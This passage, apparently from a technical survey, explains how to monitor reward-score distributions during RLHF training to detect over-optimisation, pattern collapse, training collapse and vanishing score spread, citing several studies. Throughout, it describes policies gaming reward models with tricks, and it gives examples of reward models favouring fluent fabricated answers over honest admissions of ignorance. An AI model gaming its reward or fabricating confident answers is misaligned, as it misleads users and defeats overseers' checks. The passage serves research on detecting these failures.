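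To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat, but its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. Because ordinary sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

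This is moderately reassuring because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the results come from only two reward models. They also don't address dependence between error and quality, which can cause problems even when errors are light-tailed.

### Anthropic's split-data test

In 2022, Bai and colleagues looked for signs of selected error in real preference data, using the split-data test whose point of divergence can serve as an alarm threshold. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against reward models fitted to one half of the data. One set of runs used the same 52-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, while another gave each policy a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes, fitted to the other half, then graded each policy.

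The scores diverged for policies of every size, but larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

The selection formula shows why the gap between the two scores understates the training score's error. Suppose that quality and the training reward model's error each have a variance of 1. Half of the error variance comes from mistakes that both reward models share, and half from mistakes that only the training model makes. If selection raises the training score by 4 points, the grading score rises by 3 and quality rises by 2. The gap between the scores is then 1 point, but the training score overstates the gain in quality by 2.

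The test's settings are also dated. Replies were limited to 32 tokens, and the KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty had little effect. The number of samples at which the scores diverged is therefore a poor guide for other runs, but the scores agreed early and diverged later, as the selection argument predicts.

Bai and colleagues also checked calibration, or whether people prefer the higher-scoring reply as often as the score difference predicts. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. But among pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

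The drop in accuracy among high-scoring replies has three proposed explanations. Good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data had few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. The last would lower accuracy even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated. Such a model picks the reply that people prefer 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. This result alone therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from missing data.

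Crowdworkers talked with pairs of snapshots from different points in the training of Anthropic's final policies and picked the better reply at each turn. They preferred the later snapshots, so the policies had improved, but by much less than the reward scores predicted. Bai and colleagues broke this discrepancy down in steps.

During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, but with the crowdworkers, the snapshots wrote every reply. Averaging the reward scores over the crowdworkers' actual conversations removed a significant part of the discrepancy. The researchers also tested whether score differences add up properly. If snapshot A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time, which may be too confident. They therefore counted how often the reward model scored each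 snapshot's reply higher, instead of averaging the scores, but this made little difference. The remaining discrepancy was disagreement between the reward model and people about the same replies.

When reward scores rise more than human ratings, the gap doesn't by itself measure over-optimisation, because some of it can come from testing the policy on different conversations. The comparison should use reward scores for the same conversations that people judged.

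Much larger models had written almost all of the comparison data, so from the first training step the smallest policies in these experiments wrote replies unlike those the reward model had learned from. Training was less stable for the smaller policies, and the researchers cut some runs short. They think the unfamiliar replies were the likely cause, but they also found small models harder to stabilise in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Policies more than fifty times smaller than those larger models still improved, so the reward model's scores were of some use even on unfamiliar replies.

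### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by treating the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score R:

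best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β come from the data and differ between the two methods. A larger β means that quality turns down sooner. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

best-of-n: d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gain of 1.8 at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. With β = 0.3, the peak gain rises to 3.1, at a KL divergence of about 106. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, while α stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the peak a long way, so a KL limit that suits one reward model may be much too strict or too loose for another.

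The curve for reinforcement learning is also very flat near its peak. At s times the peak's distance d, the gain is s(1 − log s) times the peak gain, whatever the coefficients. The policy has 95% of the peak gain at half the peak's KL divergence and 92% at twice the peak's KL divergence. Between those two points, the gain in proxy score about doubles, because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d over much of training. Someone watching the reward curve would see strong progress while quality hardly changed. The policy loses the whole gain by about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

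Gao and colleagues warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of training, where it gives an infinite slope. The best-of-n formula has better support because they chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies outside the reward model's training distribution. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, in which the reward model's errors depend on quality because whatever produces a large error may also make the reply worse. They can't rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models simply had heavy-tailed errors.

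Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, which is a reason to monitor the reward score itself. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes compared, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

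Another limitation is that the gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that people wouldn't make. The experiment also leaves out cases where people's choices don't reflect what they want.

Later work has mostly extended these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that other researchers found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their own contribution concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. They model a policy that must choose among replies of normally distributed quality, using only M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. The best possible gain then grows roughly as

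√min(log M, K)

With few comparisons, log M is the smaller term, so increasing the KL divergence does not raise the limit on the gain. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M but raises the limit by only about 41%.

The experiment testing the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

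Log M, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons, is not a suitable KL limit for PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of the initial policy's replies. PPO uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so its limit would have to be higher.

### High scores for good replies, ordinary scores for strange ones

A score can rise above the reference range because the replies are better. In the length example, going from 100 to 200 words improves quality and also takes the score well above any in the training data. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's later snapshots, which is evidence that actual training also improves replies.

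Best-of-n sampling can raise scores without producing unfamiliar replies. The highest-scoring of 100 replies from the initial policy has a 63% chance of scoring above that policy's 99th percentile. It is still an ordinary reply from the initial policy, and part of the gain in score reflects a real improvement. A high tail share can therefore simply mean that the policy now writes its best replies more consistently.

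With 10,000 reference scores from the initial policy, the best of 100 new replies from that policy has only about a 1% chance of scoring above all of them. If a large share of a training batch scores that high, the policy is probably writing something that the initial policy almost never wrote. This may still be an improvement, but the reward model was trained on little data like it.

An unremarkable score also doesn't show that a reply resembles the training data. The highest-scoring string from Kwa and colleagues' search scored only 2.2, even though its probability under Llama 7B-chat was about e^(−1340).

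Bai and colleagues found a more natural example in a test set that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand. Someone asks how a US presidential election works. In one answer, the responder admits to not knowing. The other answer is fluent and detailed but contains subtle errors, such as the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. They suggest this happened because the reward model had been trained only on model-written replies, not on text written by people. Because the mistake is in the difference between the two scores, it can occur even when both are inside the reference range.

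Replies that the reward model underrates are even harder to notice. If an unfamiliar kind of reply is good but scores poorly, training makes it rarer until it disappears from the policy's samples, and the scores of the remaining replies look normal.

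## What goes wrong, and how each failure appears in the scores

Unreliable scores do harm only when they affect the policy's weights, and the training algorithm transforms the scores before using them to update those weights. This can cancel a large shift that affects every reply equally, but a few extreme scores can determine most of the update even when they hardly move the average.

### From a score shift to an update

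Suppose the critic has learned to predict a reward of 1 for every reply, and the scores then jump to about 4. The policy may have found a new way to exploit the reward model, or engineers may have switched to a later checkpoint of that model. With no KL penalty and λ set to 1, every token gets an advantage of about +3. PPO then makes every sampled reply more likely, regardless of its quality.

For example, suppose a policy answers a prompt with reply A or reply B, each with probability 0.5. A is better and scores 4.5, while B scores 3.5. Each time the policy produces a reply, the update pushes it toward that reply by half that reply's advantage.

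| | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Push toward A after sampling A | Push toward A after sampling B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic predicts 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Critic predicts 1 | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.75 | −1.25 |

Every sample moves the policy toward the better reply when the critic is accurate, but with the outdated critic the direction depends on which reply the policy produced. The average push is +0.25 in both cases, because a constant added to every advantage cancels out over many samples. In a batch of only ten, however, the outdated critic moves the policy toward the worse reply whenever B comes up six times or more, which happens in about 38% of batches. PPO also goes over each batch several times, and the cancellation is exact only at the start of the first pass.

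The critic trains on the gap between its predictions and the scores, so its error shrinks once the scores stop moving. Until then, its loss is much higher than usual. If scores normally vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25. Just after a jump of 3 points, it is 3² + 0.25 = 9.25, or 37 times as high.

Most runs set λ below 1, and then the critic's error doesn't affect all tokens equally. Generalised advantage estimation first computes a one-step error for each token, which is the token's reward plus the critic's next prediction minus its current one. A token's advantage is its own error plus the later errors, with an error k tokens later multiplied by λᵏ. If the critic predicts 1 throughout the reply, every one-step error is zero except the last, which is 4 − 1 = 3. The advantages are then as follows:

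| λ | Last token | 10 tokens earlier | 50 tokens earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

When scores are above the critic's predictions and λ is 0.95, the policy gets more reinforcement for stopping now than for writing another 50 tokens and earning the same score. This bias doesn't average out over many samples. It lasts until the critic's predictions match the scores, and it reverses if scores fall below the predictions.

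Some experimental evidence suggests that the critic contributes to instability. Zheng and colleagues trained the critic alone until its loss approached zero before updating the policy. PPO was then more stable, which they attribute to better advantage estimates. The final result was about the same whether the critic started as a copy of the reward model or of the fine-tuned model.

### What normalisation removes, and what it leaves

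When λ is 1, batch normalisation removes the +3 shared by all the advantages, because it subtracts their average. The update is then the same as if the critic had predicted 4.

With λ at 0.95, the repair only partly works. Suppose every reply is 100 tokens long and scores 4. The average advantage across all tokens is about 0.6. Subtracting it leaves the last 32 tokens of each reply with positive advantages and the first 68 with negative ones, even though no reply scored higher than another.

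GRPO has no critic that can fall behind, and its group average cancels a jump from 1 to 4 in all the scores.

Neither method protects against a few extreme scores. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight replies, seven are ordinary and score between 0.5 and 1.5, and the eighth scores 9 by using a trick.

| Score | Number of replies | Advantage without the eighth reply | Advantage with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
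| 0.5 | 2 | −1.32 | −0.56 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 1.5 | 2 | +1.32 | −0.19 |
| 9.0 | 1 | – | +2.62 |

The update goes from strongly encouraging the best ordinary replies to mildly discouraging them. The differences among ordinary replies shrink to about a seventh of their former size, and the update mostly reinforces the trick.

The same thing happens in a large PPO batch. In the earlier invented example, 95% of replies had scores that followed the reference distribution and the other 5% scored 8, which moved the mean by only 0.34. If the critic predicts the same value for every reply, that 5% supplies about two thirds of the total squared advantage after normalisation. PPO's clipping limits how far each token's probability can move in one step, but the extreme replies can still set the direction of the update.

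These calculations treat a reply as a unit because the reward model gives it only one score. *S2T-RLHF* traces part of RLHF's instability to this single score, which doesn't show which words earned it. If one sentence triggers a high score, training reinforces all the other sentences in the reply just as much.

### Pattern collapse

In the best-documented case of pattern collapse, Zheng and colleagues in 2023 used plain PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts. The reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the replies to be better. After the collapse, the replies were uniformly longer.

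They also plotted the distribution of reward scores at different training steps for a random part of the validation data, which had the same format and source as the training data. The distribution kept its original shape while training was stable, but had a long tail after the pattern collapse. The tail was almost certainly at the upper end, though they don't specify this, because the policy's fixed patterns received unusually high scores. They argue that different kinds of data have different upper limits on reward, and that the best policy should therefore come from before the collapse.

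These histograms are good evidence that a long tail accompanies pattern collapse, but they come from one reward model and one family of runs. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure the tail's size or compare its timing with the judgements of people and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the tail appears early enough to serve as a warning.

The tail will probably also change during a collapse. Suppose ordinary replies score 1, replies that use a trick score 9, and the policy uses the trick more and more often. The advantages below are for GRPO with a large group of replies.

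| Replies that use the trick | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of the trick | Advantage of an ordinary reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.7 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 8.6 | 1.7 | +0.2 | −4.4 |

At first the scores have a small tail and the mean has barely moved. Halfway through, they form two separate peaks. By the end there is a single high peak, with a few ordinary replies below it that training strongly discourages. The standard deviation is the same when 95% of replies use the trick as when 5% do, so a monitor that recorded only the standard deviation would miss the change. In a real run, the trick would work better on some prompts than on others, which would blur the peaks and could produce the long tail that Zheng and colleagues saw.

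The problem also occurs with methods later than those of 2023, and with rewards computed by a program instead of a learned model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists failures from runs with such rewards on one or a few GPUs. In one, the policy loops or writes nonsense while its reward stays flat or rises, usually between steps 50 and 150. Verma attributes this to a weak KL penalty combined with a reward for surface features, such as length, keywords or format. The program counted those features correctly, but text with no useful content could also have them.

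### Training collapse

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that training collapsed repeatedly as they tuned PPO on a model with three billion parameters. They had taken the common precautions of fine-tuning the model on the preferred replies first and using a KL penalty, but in some runs the policy still suddenly refused to answer prompts or left its sentences unfinished. The average reply became shorter, the reward dropped suddenly, and training failed.

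Across more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty made collapse more likely. Between 0.3 and 0.05, smaller coefficients led to higher final rewards. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached its highest possible reward, and the resulting model was worse than the one trained at 0.05. The coefficient with the highest reward was therefore just above the range that caused collapse, so a high score didn't mean that a run was far from collapsing.

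Zheng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they added an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens. They had to limit the bonus with a threshold, and changing that threshold by only 10% made training fail. They also tried PPO on a model without supervised fine-tuning, and its language ability deteriorated badly.

Lin and colleagues found in the records of their failed runs that the critic's loss had increased significantly before the collapse or at the same time. An early rise is plausible because the loss squares each error, which makes it sensitive to a few broken replies. Suppose the critic predicts 4 and ordinary replies score about 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 10% of replies break and score about −2, the mean score falls only to 3.4, which could be mistaken for noise, but the critic's loss rises about 15-fold, from 0.25 to about 3.9.

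The critic may not have caused the collapse. Lin and colleagues tried higher, lower and changing learning rates for the critic, and none made training much more stable. They did get a much higher reward by restarting from shortly before the collapse with a new critic, but the restarted runs also collapsed easily.

Their settings also include a fixed reward baseline of 5.5625. Training normally subtracts such a baseline from every score, which keeps the critic's targets close to zero at the start. The baseline doesn't adjust if scores shift later, so if typical scores rise from 5.6 to 8.6, the critic still has to learn the extra 3.

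The critic's error could contribute to the short replies, because the update favours stopping early when λ is below 1 and the critic's predictions are too low, as in the earlier example. But refusals are short anyway, and Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Replies became longer in Zheng and colleagues' pattern collapse, so any such effect can't be the main influence on length in every run.

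Lin and colleagues didn't publish score histograms, but broken replies would probably form a cluster of low scores before the whole distribution moved down. Measuring the share of replies that score below the reference 1st percentile is a simple way to detect this cluster. In the example with 10% broken replies, that share would rise to about 10% while the mean still looked normal, if the broken replies scored below that percentile. Calculating the share separately for each category is best, because some reward models score refusals highly on harmful requests, as Anthropic's did.

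A drop in reward can also be gradual at first. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) used PPO on a 135-million-parameter model they had trained on conversations between children and caregivers. In one run, a larger language model rated each reply from 0 to 5. The average rating rose by about half a point, declined steadily from about step 3,000, and then fell sharply before the end of the first pass through the data, at step 13,750.

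Padovani and colleagues therefore evaluated the version saved at step 5,000. It scored 65.2% on a grammar test, compared with 65.5% before PPO, and 60.6% on a test of choosing the right reply in a dialogue, down from 64.3%. So 2,000 steps into the decline, the model was somewhat worse at dialogue but far from broken. The rating model wasn't trained on human comparisons and almost never gave a 0 or a 5, so the size of the decline may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

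*S2T-RLHF* lists occasional collapse and a bias toward long replies among the common failures of RLHF, and notes that careful tuning and regularisation haven't eliminated them.

### Uneven score ranges between tasks

Some failures start with differences in how the reward model scores different tasks, which exist before reinforcement learning begins. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model at Tencent on comparisons covering 61 kinds of task. The average scores differed markedly between tasks, and the score distributions for writing code and answering questions were clearly different, although the researchers had expected them to be similar.

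The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set a common zero for scores on different prompts, so a difference in average score between two kinds of prompt isn't necessarily a mistake in the reward model. It becomes a problem if training treats it as a difference in quality. Suppose code replies average 4, answers to questions average 0, and the critic hasn't yet learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so it predicts 2 for both. The average advantage is +2 for code and −2 for answers. If the batch has equal numbers of each, its mean advantage is already zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove the difference.

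Training then encourages whatever the code replies contain and discourages whatever the answers contain. The same network generates both, so features of the code replies could spread to the answers. Peng and colleagues give this as an example of what uneven scores can cause, and warn that it can happen even when training normalises the scores. They don't report how often it occurred in their runs.

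In one experiment, a policy with 176 billion parameters got worse as its reward score rose. Over 100 training steps, its win rate against the fine-tuned model fell, with GPT-4 as the judge. Normalising scores with a moving average didn't prevent the instability, probably because this subtracts the same number from every task's scores and leaves the gap between tasks unchanged.

To fix this, they replaced the reward model with an "advantage model", which estimates how much better a reply is than the expected reply to the same prompt. Its training loss has the usual comparison term, plus terms that penalize values above 2.5 for the preferred reply and below −2.5 for the rejected one. It ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as the ordinary reward model (75.3% against 74.8%), and its average scores varied less across tasks.

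GPT-4 compared policies trained with each model against the fine-tuned model they started from, on two test sets. One had general prompts. The other, which Peng and colleagues call the forget set, had 1,704 examples from the fine-tuning test data and was used to measure whether the policy had kept what it learned before PPO.

| Score used in PPO | Test set | Wins | Losses | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
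| Ordinary reward model | General | 12.7% | 12.6% | 74.7% |
| Advantage model | General | 14.9% | 10.4% | 74.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | Forget set | 16.9% | 29.3% | 53.8% |
| Advantage model | Forget set | 9.7% | 8.4% | 81.9% |

PPO with the ordinary reward model produced no net gain on general prompts and a clear loss on the forget set. The advantage model did better on both, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven averages. The advantage model also limited extreme scores and was better calibrated. Its policy tied far more often on the forget set, so part of its stability may come from changing the replies less.

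GRPO subtracts each group's average score, which removes differences in average score between tasks, but tasks can also differ in spread. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of code and question replies, and scores for replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 for code and 0.5 for questions. If training doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, code accounts for about 94% of the total squared advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both tasks equal weight.

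Engineers can detect uneven score ranges by plotting the mean and spread of the reference scores for each task before training starts. During training, the warning sign is that a policy's replies to one task start to resemble its replies to a higher-scoring task. The first task's scores shift upward if the transferred features raise them, but otherwise the scores may look normal.

### Vanishing score spread

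A group of replies can also have scores that are too similar to learn from. In Verma's catalogue this is failure F2, "advantage collapse". The standard deviation of the reward within a group falls to zero, while the mean reward is not zero. The gradient then shrinks sharply, typically between steps 30 and 80.

When all the replies to a prompt pass the check, or all of them fail, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. If each reply passes independently with probability p, all n replies in a group get the same result with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

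| Chance that a reply passes | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

A model can stop learning when it succeeds on the training prompts or when they are much too hard. Sampling a larger group of answers per prompt helps when the pass rate is 90%, but makes little difference at 99%. Verma recommends groups of at least 16, partial credit for incomplete answers, and removing prompts that are too easy or too hard.

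The spread over the whole batch can hide the problem. If the policy always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the other 40%, the batch has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, which looks healthy. But the scores within each group are identical, so the policy learns nothing from the reward. The log should therefore include the standard deviation within each group, or simply the share of groups in which all the scores are equal.

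Verma distinguishes F2 from a failure in which the policy's token distribution becomes so narrow that it writes identical replies. The spread of scores falls to zero in both. In F2, the replies can still differ in wording and method, and changing the prompts or the scoring solves the problem. When the replies are identical, the policy has stopped exploring, and new prompts alone may not restore variety.

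Verma observed F2 with program-checked rewards. A learned reward model would behave differently because it outputs a continuous number, so two different replies almost never get exactly the same score. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even tiny differences in score produce advantages of ordinary size, and the policy learns from what may be noise. The gradient wouldn't drop, so the only sign in the scores would be a small raw spread within each group. Without the division, the advantages would be close to zero, as in F2.

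### Matching score patterns to causes

Most of these patterns also have harmless explanations, and two quick checks can rule out several of them. The first compares the training log with the scores on the fixed monitoring prompts. If only the log has shifted, the mix of training prompts has probably changed. The second rescores a set of saved replies. If their scores change, the cause is in the reward model or its settings, such as the prompt template.

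When both checks come back clean, the policy's replies have changed, and someone has to read them to find out how.

| Pattern in the raw scores | Likely failure | Harmless causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole distribution moves up and keeps its shape | Over-optimisation that affects most replies | Better replies; more prompts from a high-scoring category |
| A long upper tail appears while the mean barely moves | Early pattern collapse | The policy writes its best replies more often; a few new prompts with high scores |
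| Two separate peaks appear | A trick that the policy uses in some of its replies | Two categories of prompt with different average scores |
| Scores are high and nearly equal for all replies to a prompt | Late pattern collapse, or a policy that has stopped exploring | A lower sampling temperature; prompts with only one good answer |
| A cluster of very low scores appears, then the mean drops | Training collapse | A batch of unusually hard prompts; a new length limit that cuts off replies |
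| One category shifts while the others stay put | Over-optimisation in that category, such as over-cautious replies | More room for improvement in that category |
| Pass-or-fail scores are the same for all replies to most prompts | Vanishing spread, with nothing left to learn from | The policy has mastered the current prompts and needs harder ones |
| The scores differ from the reference before the first update | A reward model that has to score unfamiliar replies | A different prompt template or reward model checkpoint |

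## What reward scores miss, and which other signals fill the gap

Zheng and colleagues published some of the best evidence that pattern collapse comes with a long upper tail in the reward scores. But they conclude that reward scores and training losses don't show whether PPO is optimising correctly, because both looked healthy in a run that collapsed. They recommend monitoring perplexity, reply length and KL divergence instead, and they list the lack of a reliable performance indicator as a limitation of their work.

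### The average and the shape of the distribution

The reward curve they criticise is an average, whereas their histograms show the individual scores. An average that rises steadily before and after a collapse does not show when the collapse began, but the shape of the distribution did change. Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to monitoring the mean than to monitoring the whole distribution.

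Zheng and colleagues describe the score distribution as identical throughout stable training. They probably mean that its shape stayed the same while the scores rose, because an identical distribution would have a constant mean, which is hard to reconcile with a rising reward curve. If the distribution had been exactly identical, any lasting rise in scores on those validation prompts would have been a warning.

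A monitor can separate a change of shape from a general rise with a simple ratio:

upper stretch = (99th percentile − median) / (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change this ratio, which is about 1.7 for any normal distribution. The table shows the ratio for the earlier invented example, with one more batch in which nearly every reply uses a high-scoring trick.

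| | Mean score | Upper stretch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| General rise | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 5% of replies score 8 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| Nearly all replies score about 8, with normal variation | 8.0 | 1.7 |

The ratio is high early in a collapse, when the mean has barely moved. Once nearly all replies use the trick, the ratio returns to normal, but by then the mean is far outside the reference range. A trick that appears in fewer than 1% of replies may not affect the ratio or the mean, so the highest score in each batch is also worth logging. Pooling prompts from several categories can stretch the distribution, so it is best to calculate the ratio within each category.

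Even the full distribution of scores doesn't reveal scoring errors that stay inside the reference range, such as the high score for a fluent but wrong answer about US elections. Zheng and colleagues found similar mistakes in their English reward model, which gave low scores to some replies that admitted a lack of information. One prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. Annotators preferred a reply that first asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that called kleicha a kind of porridge and pointed to an article, because that reply looked like an answer.

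Suppose a policy starts replacing honest replies that score 1.0 with invented ones that score 2.0 on 10% of prompts. The mean rises by 0.1, and no score leaves the reference range. The statistics would look like those of a run making slow, healthy progress. No threshold on the scores can detect this problem, because the reward model gives the invented replies higher scores.

### Perplexity, reply length and KL divergence

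Zheng and colleagues found it hard to tell which of two similar policies was better, but feasible to notice a serious deviation. They compared the training curves of good and bad policies to find signals other than reward scores that would reveal such a deviation. The collapsed policy wrote uniformly longer replies and had lower perplexity on them.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. For a reply of T tokens, it is

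perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of the tokens' log probabilities)

If the policy gives each token it generates a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and it falls to 2 if the probability rises to 0.5. Perplexity therefore falls when a policy keeps using a few fixed patterns, because it gives each next token a probability close to 1.

These signals overlap. The KL estimate for one reply depends only on its length and its perplexity under each model:

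KL estimate = T × log(perplexity under the reference model / perplexity under the policy)

The KL estimate for a whole reply can rise because replies get longer, even if the policy differs no more from the reference model at each token. For example, a 200-token reply with a perplexity of 3.3 under the reference model and 3.0 under the policy has a KL estimate of about 19 nats. A 400-token reply with the same perplexities has an estimate of about 38 nats. So when length and KL divergence rise together, the rise in KL may only reflect the longer replies. Logging KL divergence per token as well as per reply shows whether length explains the increase.

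The ratio also helps to interpret a fall in perplexity. If both perplexities fall by the same factor, the policy is writing text that is also predictable under the reference model, such as a stock refusal. If the policy's perplexity falls while the reference model's rises, the policy is assigning higher probability to text that the reference model would rarely write. This would happen at first if the policy repeated a rare token because of a quirk in the reward model.

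These signals can also change in healthy runs. Zheng and colleagues found that length and perplexity changed in a similar way early in training under every method they tried, including those that remained stable, and suggest that a bias in the reward model may be responsible. An alarm based on any departure from the initial policy would therefore go off in every run. An alarm based on length also needs an upper and a lower limit, because replies became shorter when Lin and colleagues' training runs collapsed.

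KL divergence is arguably a better measure of trouble. With a KL penalty, Zheng and colleagues improved the quality of replies considerably while the divergence stayed close to zero. A policy can therefore improve without a large or rapid rise in divergence, at least from their starting model. But low divergence doesn't prove that a run is safe, because rare replies with extreme scores can add almost nothing to it.

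PPO-max, the training recipe that came out of this work, ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, human annotators preferred the English policy 62% of the time and its fine-tuned starting model 5% of the time. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results support the recipe, but they don't test how well the signals detect instability. Zheng and colleagues chose the signals after seeing which runs had gone wrong, and they didn't set thresholds or count how many healthy runs each signal would have wrongly flagged.

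### An expected score for a given distance

Reward scores are more informative alongside KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found that score gains were roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a monitor can use the divergence to estimate what score to expect.

The relation has a simple explanation when the policy has moved only a little. Suppose training moves the policy's weights a small distance δ in some direction. The average score then changes roughly in proportion to δ. KL divergence behaves differently because it is zero at the starting point and can't be negative anywhere. The starting point is therefore a minimum, where the slope is zero, and the divergence grows in proportion to δ² instead. Substituting one into the other gives

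score gain ≈ c × √KL

where c is a constant that depends on the direction. This argument covers only small movements, so it doesn't explain why the line stayed nearly straight for so long.

For larger movements, there is a useful upper limit. Suppose the initial policy's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β then raises the average score by σ²/β and costs a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

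largest possible score gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

With σ = 1, the score can rise by at most 2 points at a divergence of 2 nats, 4 points at 8 nats and 6 points at 18 nats. A real policy will gain less because some of its changes increase the divergence without raising the score.

If a policy gains more than this limit, the initial scores can't have been normally distributed. Their upper tail must have been longer than it looked, and the policy has found replies in it. Engineers can estimate σ before training by scoring several replies to each monitoring prompt, so they don't need an earlier failed run to set a threshold. However, the limit is high, and a policy could over-optimise badly without reaching it.

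Engineers can get a tighter expectation by fitting the slope c early in a run, then looking for scores well below the line as well as above it. If c is 0.5, the expected gain at 36 nats is 3.0. A gain of only 1.2 would mean the policy is still changing but getting little reward for it. The policy may be drifting, or its replies may just be longer.

A reward score that keeps rising roughly in proportion to √KL is weak evidence that training is healthy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score used in training kept following this trend while the gold score levelled off and fell. The trend describes how the policy raises the reward model's scores, whether or not those scores are right.

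Zheng and colleagues looked for the same relation and found it weak "for smaller models". They worked mainly with policies of seven billion parameters and had not yet studied the effect of size. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues observed the relation in all their runs, including those with policies of only 13 million parameters.

The stage of training may matter more. Bai and colleagues report the straight line early in training. Zheng and colleagues studied a run that later collapsed, and found that the over-optimised policy's replies were unlike those the reward model was trained on. The relationship could easily stop being linear at that point. In any case, a slope from one published run is a poor guide to another, and engineers should first check that their own healthy runs follow a line.

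### Distances inside the reward model

A reward model reduces a reply to one number, so very different replies can have the same score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces InfoRM, a reward model whose internal representation of a reply can also be used for monitoring.

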